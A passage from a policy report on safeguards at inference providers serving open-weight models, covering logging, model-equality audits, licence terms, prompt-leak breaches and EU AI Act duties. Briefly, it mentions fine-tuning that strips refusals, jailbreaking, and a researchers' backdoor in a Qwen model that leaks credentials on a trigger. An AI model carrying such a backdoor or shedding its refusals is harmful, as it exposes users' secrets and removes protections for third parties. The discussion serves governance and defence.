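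A ban is the strongest penalty, but it is weak for open-weight models. A customer whom Fireworks bans from K3 can open an account with another provider and keep using the same model. Anthropic first slows an account, then suspends it and finally closes it, and the customer then loses access to Claude unless they can get it under another name or through another seller.

#### Keeping records

A provider can use logs to investigate incidents afterwards, test a new filter on old traffic, and show the authorities what happened. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud AI platform, Vertex AI, keeps them for 90. Fireworks keeps no such logs by default for open models.

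Storing logs costs little compared with the computing needed to run a large model. The larger burden is being responsible for a collection of private conversations that thieves, courts and curious employees may want to see. The value of logs also depends on how well the provider reviews them. With 10,000 false alarms a day, a provider could easily hold a record of a serious crime for a month and delete it unread.

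### Is the provider serving the published model?

Besides these controls on customers, there are checks on the provider, because a developer's safety tests apply only to the weights and settings tested. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantizing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a 2025 paper on detecting such changes, notes that high running costs and pressure for fast replies encourage both.

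The same model can behave differently at different providers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies with answers from Meta's published Llama weights. Amazon Bedrock's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models differed most from the other providers' versions. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could change the output. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers, and Together.ai mentioned quantization.

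*DiFR* (2025) sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off. The services varied substantially in how closely their answers matched the reference set-up. The test does not identify the causes of these differences. Some could be due to poor service, such as heavy quantization, and some could be harmless, such as a different template for formatting the conversation.

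Developers have a commercial reason to check how providers run their models. Moonshot received complaints about odd test scores for its K2 Thinking model and traced many of them to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks each word. It also tested various providers, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between their services and Moonshot's. In April 2026 Moonshot published a set of six checks covering settings, reading text in images, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool use and coding. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits when customers doubt its competitors, but anyone can run the checks except the coding one, which Moonshot has not released.

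Resellers can be harder to verify. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which use their own credentials to sell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. It warns researchers that safety results from an unverified service may describe a different model from the one named. A high refusal rate from such a service could make the named model look safer than it is.

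The most important question for safeguards is whether the same open-weight model refuses harmful requests equally often at different providers, and no published comparison appears to measure this. *Model Equality Testing* used coding, chat and Wikipedia prompts, and none of Moonshot's six checks covers refusals. Quantization or a changed template might weaken refusals, strengthen them or have no effect.

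An outside tester also has to avoid being recognized, since a dishonest provider could send suspected test prompts to the proper model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. A perfect match shows only that the provider is serving the published weights, which it could do without using filters, keeping logs or knowing who its customers are.

### How ready these controls are

Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated how close each mechanism is to practical use.

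| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Account identity, output filters, rate limits, suspension |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration, taking roughly 2 to 3 years | 2 | Proof from sealed hardware of what software is running |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, with a wait of roughly 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
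| Speculative | An academic idea without a working product | 1 | Energy monitoring of individual requests |

Ansari counts a mechanism among the 15 if the commercial technology for it exists, and says this does not make the mechanism complete or hard to evade as a tool of regulation. One of the 15, reporting the results of capability tests, qualifies only because companies publish results. Outsiders have no independent proof that the tests ran as described. The evidence comes mainly from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 2026, with a lighter survey of Amazon. Google and Amazon also serve open-weight models, but the sample includes no specialist provider such as Fireworks. A small firm could adopt the same technology but might not have the staff to answer alarms.

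Ansari then assessed each mechanism against opponents with three levels of resources in four roles: developer, deployer (whoever runs the model), user and fine-tuner. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

The results are much worse when the opponent runs its own copy of the model. No mechanism is adequate against a state-level deployer, and 17 are inadequate, because the deployer can leave the controls out. Rate limiting is rated "partial" on the argument that even such a deployer must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A government running K3 on its own servers for its own purposes would not need one.

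Ansari's ratings for fine-tuners probably understate what an inference provider can do. The paper rates output filtering inadequate against a fine-tuner of medium or high capability, even though retraining a model does not remove a separate filter on the provider's servers. Ansari acknowledges this but scores the whole mechanism cautiously.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. An engineer who had not worked on the paper independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted version treats near misses leniently. The unweighted figure is 0.53, and changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. The check supports the general picture on readiness, but it did not cover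 the ratings of the mechanisms against different opponents, on which the paper's more pessimistic conclusions rest.

### Arrangements that weaken the controls

Large customers often buy alternatives to a shared API, some of which reduce what the provider can see. The effects below follow from how each arrangement works, but contracts can strengthen or weaken them.

| Control | Dedicated endpoint | Customer's own weights | Zero data retention | Encrypted computing |
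|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Work, but may use capacity the customer has paid for | Text filters work; probes need retraining | Work while the request is being answered | Work only inside the sealed area |
| Account review | Harder if one customer serves many people | Harder without a record of the model's normal behaviour | Limited to the current conversation and any saved counts | Limited to billing data, unless the sealed software sends alerts |
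| Identity checks | Easier, since there is a contract | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rate limits | Often only the limit of the hardware | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Logs | Depend on the contract | Unchanged | No stored text | No text the provider can read |
| Bans | Possible | Possible | Possible, with less evidence | Possible, with little evidence |
| Checking the weights | Outsiders cannot test a private endpoint | No published original for comparison | Unchanged | Stronger, with proof from the hardware |

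Customer-supplied weights are the most awkward case for an inference provider. The model may no longer refuse harmful requests, and the provider has no safety tests to rely on, so it has to decide whether to require a text filter for a customer who chose the service in order to control the model.

Zero data retention means that the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. It can still block text, because a filter can check the text before the provider deletes it, but it can't investigate the text later. Without keeping the prompts, the provider can also record that an account triggered the biology filter four times in a week. That count can justify a closer look at the account, but it gives the customer little information to use in an appeal.

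With encrypted computing, the customer encrypts the request, and the processor decrypts it in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. Google sells machines with encrypted computing, and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips support it. Ansari found that none of the four companies offered it through their model APIs.

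The same technology could strengthen oversight. If the sealed area contains a filter as well as the model, the attestation can show a customer or regulator that both are present, while the provider's staff still cannot read the conversation. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for building controls into hardware in this way so that countries can keep the benefits of open weights. Gomes also recognises the difficulties, including older chips that lack the feature and the risk to civil liberties if governments control what counts as approved software. A filter that nobody can observe is also difficult to correct when it makes mistakes.

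### The conflict with privacy

People put medical histories, legal problems, unpublished research and company source code into these systems. Ansari compares monitoring their requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and finds it unsettled whether privacy law allows the detailed monitoring that effective enforcement would need. In the example of 10 million requests, if reviewers read every alarm, more than 99.9% of the requests they read would be harmless. Customers can also rarely check whether the provider keeps its promises about their data, so they have to trust it.

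One reply is that a provider can check every request with an automatic filter and store only those the filter flags. In the example, that means storing about 10,000 requests a day instead of 10 million. The provider would have no record of the harmful request that the filter missed, or of the ordinary-looking steps that come before a flagged one.

Another option is to keep full records only where the danger is greatest. Google does this on Vertex AI for designated models, including Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Claude Opus from version 4.7. It keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of how the model's developer handles its own logs. This requirement doesn't apply to less capable models, but Google's standard abuse monitoring still does.

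Copying this arrangement for open-weight models would be difficult. Anthropic decides which companies may sell Claude, so a customer who dislikes Google's 60-day log has few other places to buy it. Nobody has that control over K3 once the weights are public. If one provider starts keeping records of K3 conversations, customers who object, including those the records were meant to catch, can move to a provider that keeps none.

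## What do licences, service terms and voluntary guidance ask of inference providers today?

Most popular open-weight models come without any safety conditions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, alter and sell the model. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy, a list of uses the developer forbids. A firm that sells access to a model without such a policy generally has no safety obligations to the developer.

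### Licences with and without limits on use

Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for a developer to add limits on use, although it does not expressly forbid them. The licence grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require the recipient to accept anything, and already lists everything that someone passing on copies must do. Those requirements barely affect an inference provider, which sells a model's outputs without passing on copies of the model. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rules out discrimination between fields of use, so a licence that bans weapons work cannot qualify as open source.

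OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can therefore run the model on isolated classified networks without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. Commercial providers can also run the model without either.

Meta and Google have attached more conditions. The Llama 3.1 licence incorporates Meta's acceptable-use policy, and Google released Gemma 2 under its own terms with a separate Prohibited Use Policy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a technical paper whose appendix covers the licences of the models it used, says Meta's terms apply to "redistribution or provision of Llama-derived models" and include naming, attribution and acceptable-use requirements. The word "provision" extends those terms to firms that sell access to a model without distributing its weights. Models derived from Gemma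 also carry Google's notices and use restrictions. Google may have since loosened its terms, as a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News says Gemma 4 lacks the restrictions of earlier versions.

Passing on a restriction is much less demanding than enforcing it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that, under the related family of Responsible AI Licences, a licensee has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the people it supplies, and the developer cannot sue those people directly. On that reading, a provider could copy the developer's list of banned uses into its own terms and never filter a request.

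The developer's legal position is also weak. These documents are mostly copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. A use policy could instead bind people as a contract, but only if they agreed to it or at least had proper notice of it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample in Chae and colleagues, mostly carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions it, so a provider could reasonably say it never agreed to the policy. The 2024 study nevertheless predicts that private firms will comply with use policies to avoid the legal risk of ignoring them.

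Some licences restrict selling access to a model instead of what users do with it. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) notes that companies sometimes release permissive and restricted versions within the same model family, so a provider has to check each version's licence. NVIDIA (2026) requires compliance with export and sanctions law, including rules on who may use the technology and for what.

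| Licence | Limits on what users may do | Consequence for a firm selling access |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | None | May sell freely |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's acceptable-use policy | Must follow the policy and the naming and attribution rules |
| Gemma 2 | Google's Prohibited Use Policy | Must carry the notices and restrictions |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Trade and sanctions law | Must comply with that law |
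| Mistral's non-production licence | No commercial supply | May not sell access |
| Kimi K3 | Mainly commercial | Needs an agreement with Moonshot above a revenue threshold |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models under licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining a growing share of downloads, while the share under fully open licences was falling. The count by Chae and colleagues covers models at one date, so it does not contradict this trend.

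### Kimi K3 and the $20 million threshold

Moonshot's licence for K3 gives the developer more power over inference providers than the other open licences do. A company with revenue above $20 million a year must "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before selling the model as a service. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally without paying.

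The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) compared this clause with the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The older licence required a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product. The new revenue threshold is a twelfth as high, and the company must now obtain Moonshot's agreement. The clause also takes into account the revenue and business of a company's affiliates, and it covers derivative works, so a provider cannot avoid it by serving a fine-tuned K3.

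Under such an agreement, Moonshot could require a provider to filter requests about weapons, suspend abusive accounts, or pass Moonshot's published checks that the provider runs the model correctly. Because the provider would sign the agreement, Moonshot would not have to rely on copyright in the weights, which is uncertain, or on the provider having noticed a policy. Moonshot could also withdraw permission from a provider that broke the terms, which no developer can do under MIT or Apache 2.0.

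The public terms are commercial, such as those in Moonshot's talks with the large American cloud companies. The Chinese IT firm Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the details, according to Outlook Business. Moonshot earns more when its partners sell more, so it has a reason to be lenient with them. Any safety terms would leave out smaller sellers and private users, and a signed contract would expose American providers to US trade controls.

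### What providers ask of their customers

An inference provider can impose its own rules on customers whatever the licence says. Default settings matter a lot because many customers never change them. For example, a Fireworks model comes with Microsoft's standard guardrail by default when a customer buys it through Foundry, but not when the customer buys it directly from Fireworks.

OpenRouter leaves more to the customer. Unless the customer changes a setting from "allow" to "deny", it can send requests to providers that may store data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a report by the privacy community anoni.net. Another setting limits requests to endpoints, a provider's access points for particular models, where the provider promises zero data retention. Turning off training on prompts in the account settings does not exclude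 providers that store prompts without training on them.

Some services require little from new customers before giving them free access. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, compares the free tiers of several services.

| Service | Free allowance | Requirement or further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1 billion tokens a month | Verified phone number, no payment card |
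| Cerebras | About 1 million tokens a day on most free models | 30 requests a minute |
| SambaNova | 200,000 tokens a day | 20 requests a day |
| OpenRouter | 50 requests a day on free models | 1,000 a day after a single $10 payment |
| Cohere | 1,000 requests a month | 20 requests a minute |

Mistral had the most demanding sign-up step in Intezer's group, a phone check, and its free plan also has a large allowance. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack, and a month of Mistral's free plan would cover ten attempts of that length. One such attempt would take about 100 days on Cerebras' free tier and 500 on SambaNova's. These limits control the providers' costs, and any effect on misuse is incidental. Someone with several phone numbers or accounts can multiply their allowance.

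### How restrictions disappear when people re-upload a model

A provider that wants to respect a developer's restrictions first has to find them. People fine-tune, compress and merge models and upload the results, and the limits on use survive only if each uploader repeats them.

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. The researchers collected data on 2.1 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and mapped about a million links showing which model came from which. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful use, through up to ten generations.

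The share of descendants still displaying such restrictions fell by half every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59% would display them after one generation, 35% after two and 12% after four. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the public records of a model and its ancestors were complete enough to judge which restrictions applied. The records were complete enough for 38% of models one generation from the source and 9% of models seven generations away. The researchers call seven generations the "governance horizon" because the share drops below 20% at that point, although most models already fail the test after one generation.

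The study covers what an outsider can see, but a restriction may bind someone who has no way of discovering it. Xu and colleagues stress that legal obligations do not lapse after a set number of generations. Their software identified restrictions by scanning licence text, and its results matched human review in 95% of sampled cases.

Part of the problem lies with repositories. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence would inherit its ancestors' terms. The horizon did not move when fewer than half of the affected models followed the rule, partly because many model families have no licence to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with restrictions as the default, worked better, moving the horizon on average from seven generations to nearly 20 at 75% compliance.

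Licence restrictions are lost even more often when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. Licences written for AI models, such as Llama's, carried over to the application in only 4.2% of cases, while permissive licences were kept through the whole chain in 95.1%. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used the coding model StarCoder, 314 did not keep its licence. The team compared licence labels, not full legal texts, and could include only models that declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. A missing label does not release an application's builder from the model's terms, but the next user has no record of them.

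Repositories can enforce a restriction when they notice a breach. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to sing in Xi Jinping's voice. Its staff cited a clause in an underlying project's licence that barred political use. They could identify the clause and the breach because the model's name and purpose were obvious.

#### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

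A model's origin can be even harder to see in a commercial product. The AI coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 to more than a million daily users, and its announcement did not mention that the model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

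Moonshot did not treat Cursor's omission of the model's name as a breach, although Kimi licences before K3 required large companies to display it. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks' training and inference platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". This private deal may have replaced the public licence's display requirement, but neither company has published the deal.

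Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, takes the case as a sign that cloud intermediaries leave licence obligations in force in theory but make them invisible to customers. Safeguards have the same problem. A customer who did not know that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5 could not look up Moonshot's safety tests, or ask whether Cursor had repeated them after its own extensive training.

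### Whether providers keep their promises about data

Service terms also bind the provider, and researchers have tested one group of those promises. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working credentials that no legitimate user would touch, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Anyone who used one of these "canaries" must have read the prompt that contained it. HD Moore, Dragos' chief research officer, published the results on 19 November as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

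Attackers had broken into three providers, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that in the largest theft the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. They tested some of the stolen keys within hours. The providers were processing real customers' requests alongside Dragos's bait, so Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those too. At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention.

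Other leaks did not require a break-in. One marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sends each request to the reseller offering the lowest price, and resellers can read and keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some American providers passed prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and that one planted link turned up in an internal company chat in China.

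OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers without naming them, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and notified customers who might have been affected. It said the research had found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that OpenRouter has not linked the removals to those companies' disclosures.

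The companies' own accounts describe quite different failures.

| Company | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server handling DeepSeek requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November |
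| MiniMax | Its security software extracted links from forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and opened some of them |

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says it has turned off this software on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

Dragos' method misses anyone who read a prompt and left the bait alone, so it probably undercounts leaks. It also measures only how providers handle data, not whether they block harmful requests. The results still matter for misuse because a duty to keep records would put more prompts at risk in a breach like the one at Together AI, where the outsider got stored prompts. The breaches also show that a customer cannot rely on a zero-retention promise if an attacker is already inside the servers.

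### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Organisations that run a model themselves have no provider's terms to rely on. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for them, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises. It warns that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable", so whoever runs the model may have to supply their own. The guidance groups risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

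The first recommended step is to confirm which file the organisation has. Someone may have modified or repackaged the model between the developer and the organisation, weakening its safeguards without affecting its performance. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the published original. If there is no signature, the organisation should record the model's integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a Qwen model that made it hand over a project's credentials in response to a trigger, and they doubted that most organisations' tools would detect it.

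A signature cannot show that the original developer trained the model honestly or that its refusals work. The guidance therefore also recommends filters on requests and answers, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, which an organisation can update faster than it can retrain a model. Inference providers can follow the same advice, often more easily than a customer with a small security team.

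The guidance is voluntary, and Microsoft and NVIDIA both benefit from the use of open-weight models. Microsoft sells access to them, and NVIDIA sells the processors that run them. Microsoft concedes in its public case for open weights that they carry "real and distinct risks".

### Why safeguards earn a provider so little

Providers selling the same open-weight model have few ways to distinguish themselves. According to Willison, OpenRouter listed K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot released the weights, and most of them charged the same as Moonshot. A provider that raised its price to pay for better filters would be competing with cheaper offers of the same model on the same site.

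The computing cost of filtering may be small. If computing made up the whole price of K3, a filter that needed 1% more computing would add 15 cents to the $15 charge for a million output tokens. A heavier system, like those that took up to 16% of total computing in some OpenAI launches, would add up to a few dollars. Paying staff to review alarms and losing customers after false refusals could cost more than the computing for either system.

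Most of the benefit of a provider's safeguards goes to people other than its customers. A hospital whose network was protected because a provider blocked an attack will never know which provider did so, and the provider's paying customers see no benefit. They may be worse off, since filters sometimes block legitimate work and logs expose their data. The lowest-price marketplace that Dragos examined is an extreme case, because the cheapest seller gets the request even if it is an anonymous individual who reads the prompts.

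Customers do have leverage over providers when their own interests are at stake. OpenRouter acted within days of the Dragos report, is adapting the canary method for continuous testing, and says providers "will need to meet" its rising standard to stay on the platform. Its decisions may soon matter more, because it announced on 16 November that it now powers inference on Hugging Face. A router could similarly test filters by sending each provider harmless imitations of dangerous requests and publishing which ones the provider blocked. It has less reason to do so, because its customers are harmed when a provider leaks their prompts but rarely when a provider answers someone else's dangerous question.

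Large companies could ask for more when they vet suppliers. PromptArmor, which monitors software suppliers for its customers, already tracks when a supplier adds an inference provider such as Fireworks or Together, because the supplier often starts using open-weight models soon afterwards. These checks mostly concern where the data goes and who made the model. A buyer could add questions about filters, account bans and retesting after fine-tuning, especially if an incident might embarrass it or interrupt its service.

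Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more, or refusing cover, when a provider has no safeguards against misuse, but only if misuse cost the provider money. At present a victim would struggle to find out which provider the attacker used, particularly if the provider kept no logs, and would then have to show that the provider owed them a duty. Insurers therefore have little reason to charge for a loss that the provider is unlikely to have to pay.

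## What does European Union law require of inference providers and modifiers?

European Union law requires little of a firm that only runs someone else's open-weight model. The main law, the AI Act, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, the applications built with those models. The model rules apply to the company that first brings a model to the European market, usually the developer. An inference provider has duties mainly if it offers its own application or supplies a customer whose application the Act classes as high-risk. Most modifiers use too little computing power for the model rules to apply to them, even if they remove a model's refusals.

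### The EU model provider

Under the AI Act, a "provider" of a general-purpose model is a company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. This is usually a different company from the inference provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

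A company places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the guidelines treat the developer as the provider. They give no example of an inference provider, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before Fireworks did, so Moonshot is the model provider under the Act, assuming European customers could use its service from the start. Moonshot is based in Beijing, but the Act applies to companies anywhere that supply the EU market.

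EU law normally requires every model provider to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that integrate the model into an AI system, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. An inference provider that sells only raw access to a model does not integrate it into an AI system, so it has no clear right to the information meant for companies that do.

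A developer can avoid being the model's provider under EU law by excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another firm then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission considers that firm the model's provider, so it would have to document a model it did not train. The exclusion must be unequivocal, and some licences do not meet that standard. Meta's Llama 4 terms, for example, withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU, but allow end users there to use products that contain the model.

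The guidelines do not explain what happens when a firm sells plain API access to an excluded model. Such a firm brings the model to Europe, but it neither developed the model nor had someone else develop it, so the Act's definition of a provider fits it poorly.

### When serving a model brings duties

Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. An inference provider that sells K3 through an API is selling access to a model, but if it offers a chatbot under its own brand, it supplies a system and takes on the duties for systems. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026, and generated content has to carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to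 add the marks. Companies that ignore these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the supplier has not put in reasonable safeguards.

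The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It suggests that a company with effective control over a system, for instance through a web interface, could also track and report methods of misuse. This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring safeguards when a model is served to users, though it covers only one kind of harm. The duty falls on whoever supplies the system, so a firm selling raw access to an image model could argue that its customer is the supplier.

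#### High-risk uses

The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring exams. If the logistics company that uses K3 through Fireworks builds a tool to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Fireworks would be supplying a service used in that system, so Article 25 would require it to sign an agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

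An inference provider can also become the provider of a high-risk system by selling its own recruitment tool, putting its brand on someone else's, or changing the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is harder to identify. A customer could therefore turn an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system without the seller noticing.

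A customer who makes an AI system high-risk becomes its new provider, and the original seller must help with documentation, known faults and access for testing. The seller can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not make the system high-risk. The rule on written agreements has no exception for sellers who make such a statement. It exempts free and open-source tools but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by releasing a model under an open licence.

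The Omnibus added fines for breaking both rules but delayed the high-risk requirements, which will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These requirements are mainly meant to make applications reliable and fair. They do not require Fireworks to look for customers trying to make weapons or break into networks.

### What the open-source exemption covers

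Under EU law, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, prepare information for companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, alter and redistribute the model. The guidelines rule out non-commercial licences, bans on redistribution, and licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set this limit at 700 million monthly users. Kimi K3's $20 million revenue threshold for firms selling access probably disqualifies it too, because the guidelines count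 it as monetisation when use is free only up to a certain scale.

Other ways of making money from the model can also disqualify it, such as offering it only on the developer's own paid platform or collecting users' personal data for purposes other than security. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside a model that stays freely available.

A model can qualify for the open-source exemption even if its licence limits dangerous uses. The Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate and based on objective criteria, although the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow them. A developer could therefore ban the use of its model for weapons work and keep the exemption.

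#### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group, and the Commission can designate others. The exemption exists because published weights and documentation already make a model transparent. But openness does not make a model less able to cause large-scale harm, and it removes the developer's control over who uses the model.

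K3 very probably exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. With about 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The Commission also counts later training and the computing used to produce private synthetic data toward the total.

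Developers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. They must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason to remove it from the group.

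The duty to assess and reduce risks continues throughout the model's life, including after release. Much of an open-weight model's use takes place on servers the developer cannot monitor. Moonshot can monitor its own API and study public reports of misuse, but it has no way to collect incident reports from every company running K3.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives EU model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make the Code binding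 on the whole industry.

The Code's safety chapter is much more specific about misuse than the Act is. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives malicious use relatively little attention, while the Code requires extensive prevention measures. The Code's suggested measures include filtering training data, training models to refuse, and monitoring requests and answers. Under the Code, developers should make safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

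Open-weight developers will find this expectation hard to meet. Refusals are easy to remove, filtering the training data only makes an attack harder, and a developer cannot monitor requests on other companies' servers. In some cases, developers may have to keep the weights private to meet the expectation fully. The Code does not apply to a company that only serves the model, even though that company could monitor the requests.

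### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The European Commission says the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under its indicative threshold, a company probably meets this test if the training it does takes more than a third of the computation (FLOP) used to train the original model.

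For a model trained with 4×10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table compares the possible cutoffs with the compute used in a 10²⁰ FLOP fine-tune that removes a model's refusals.

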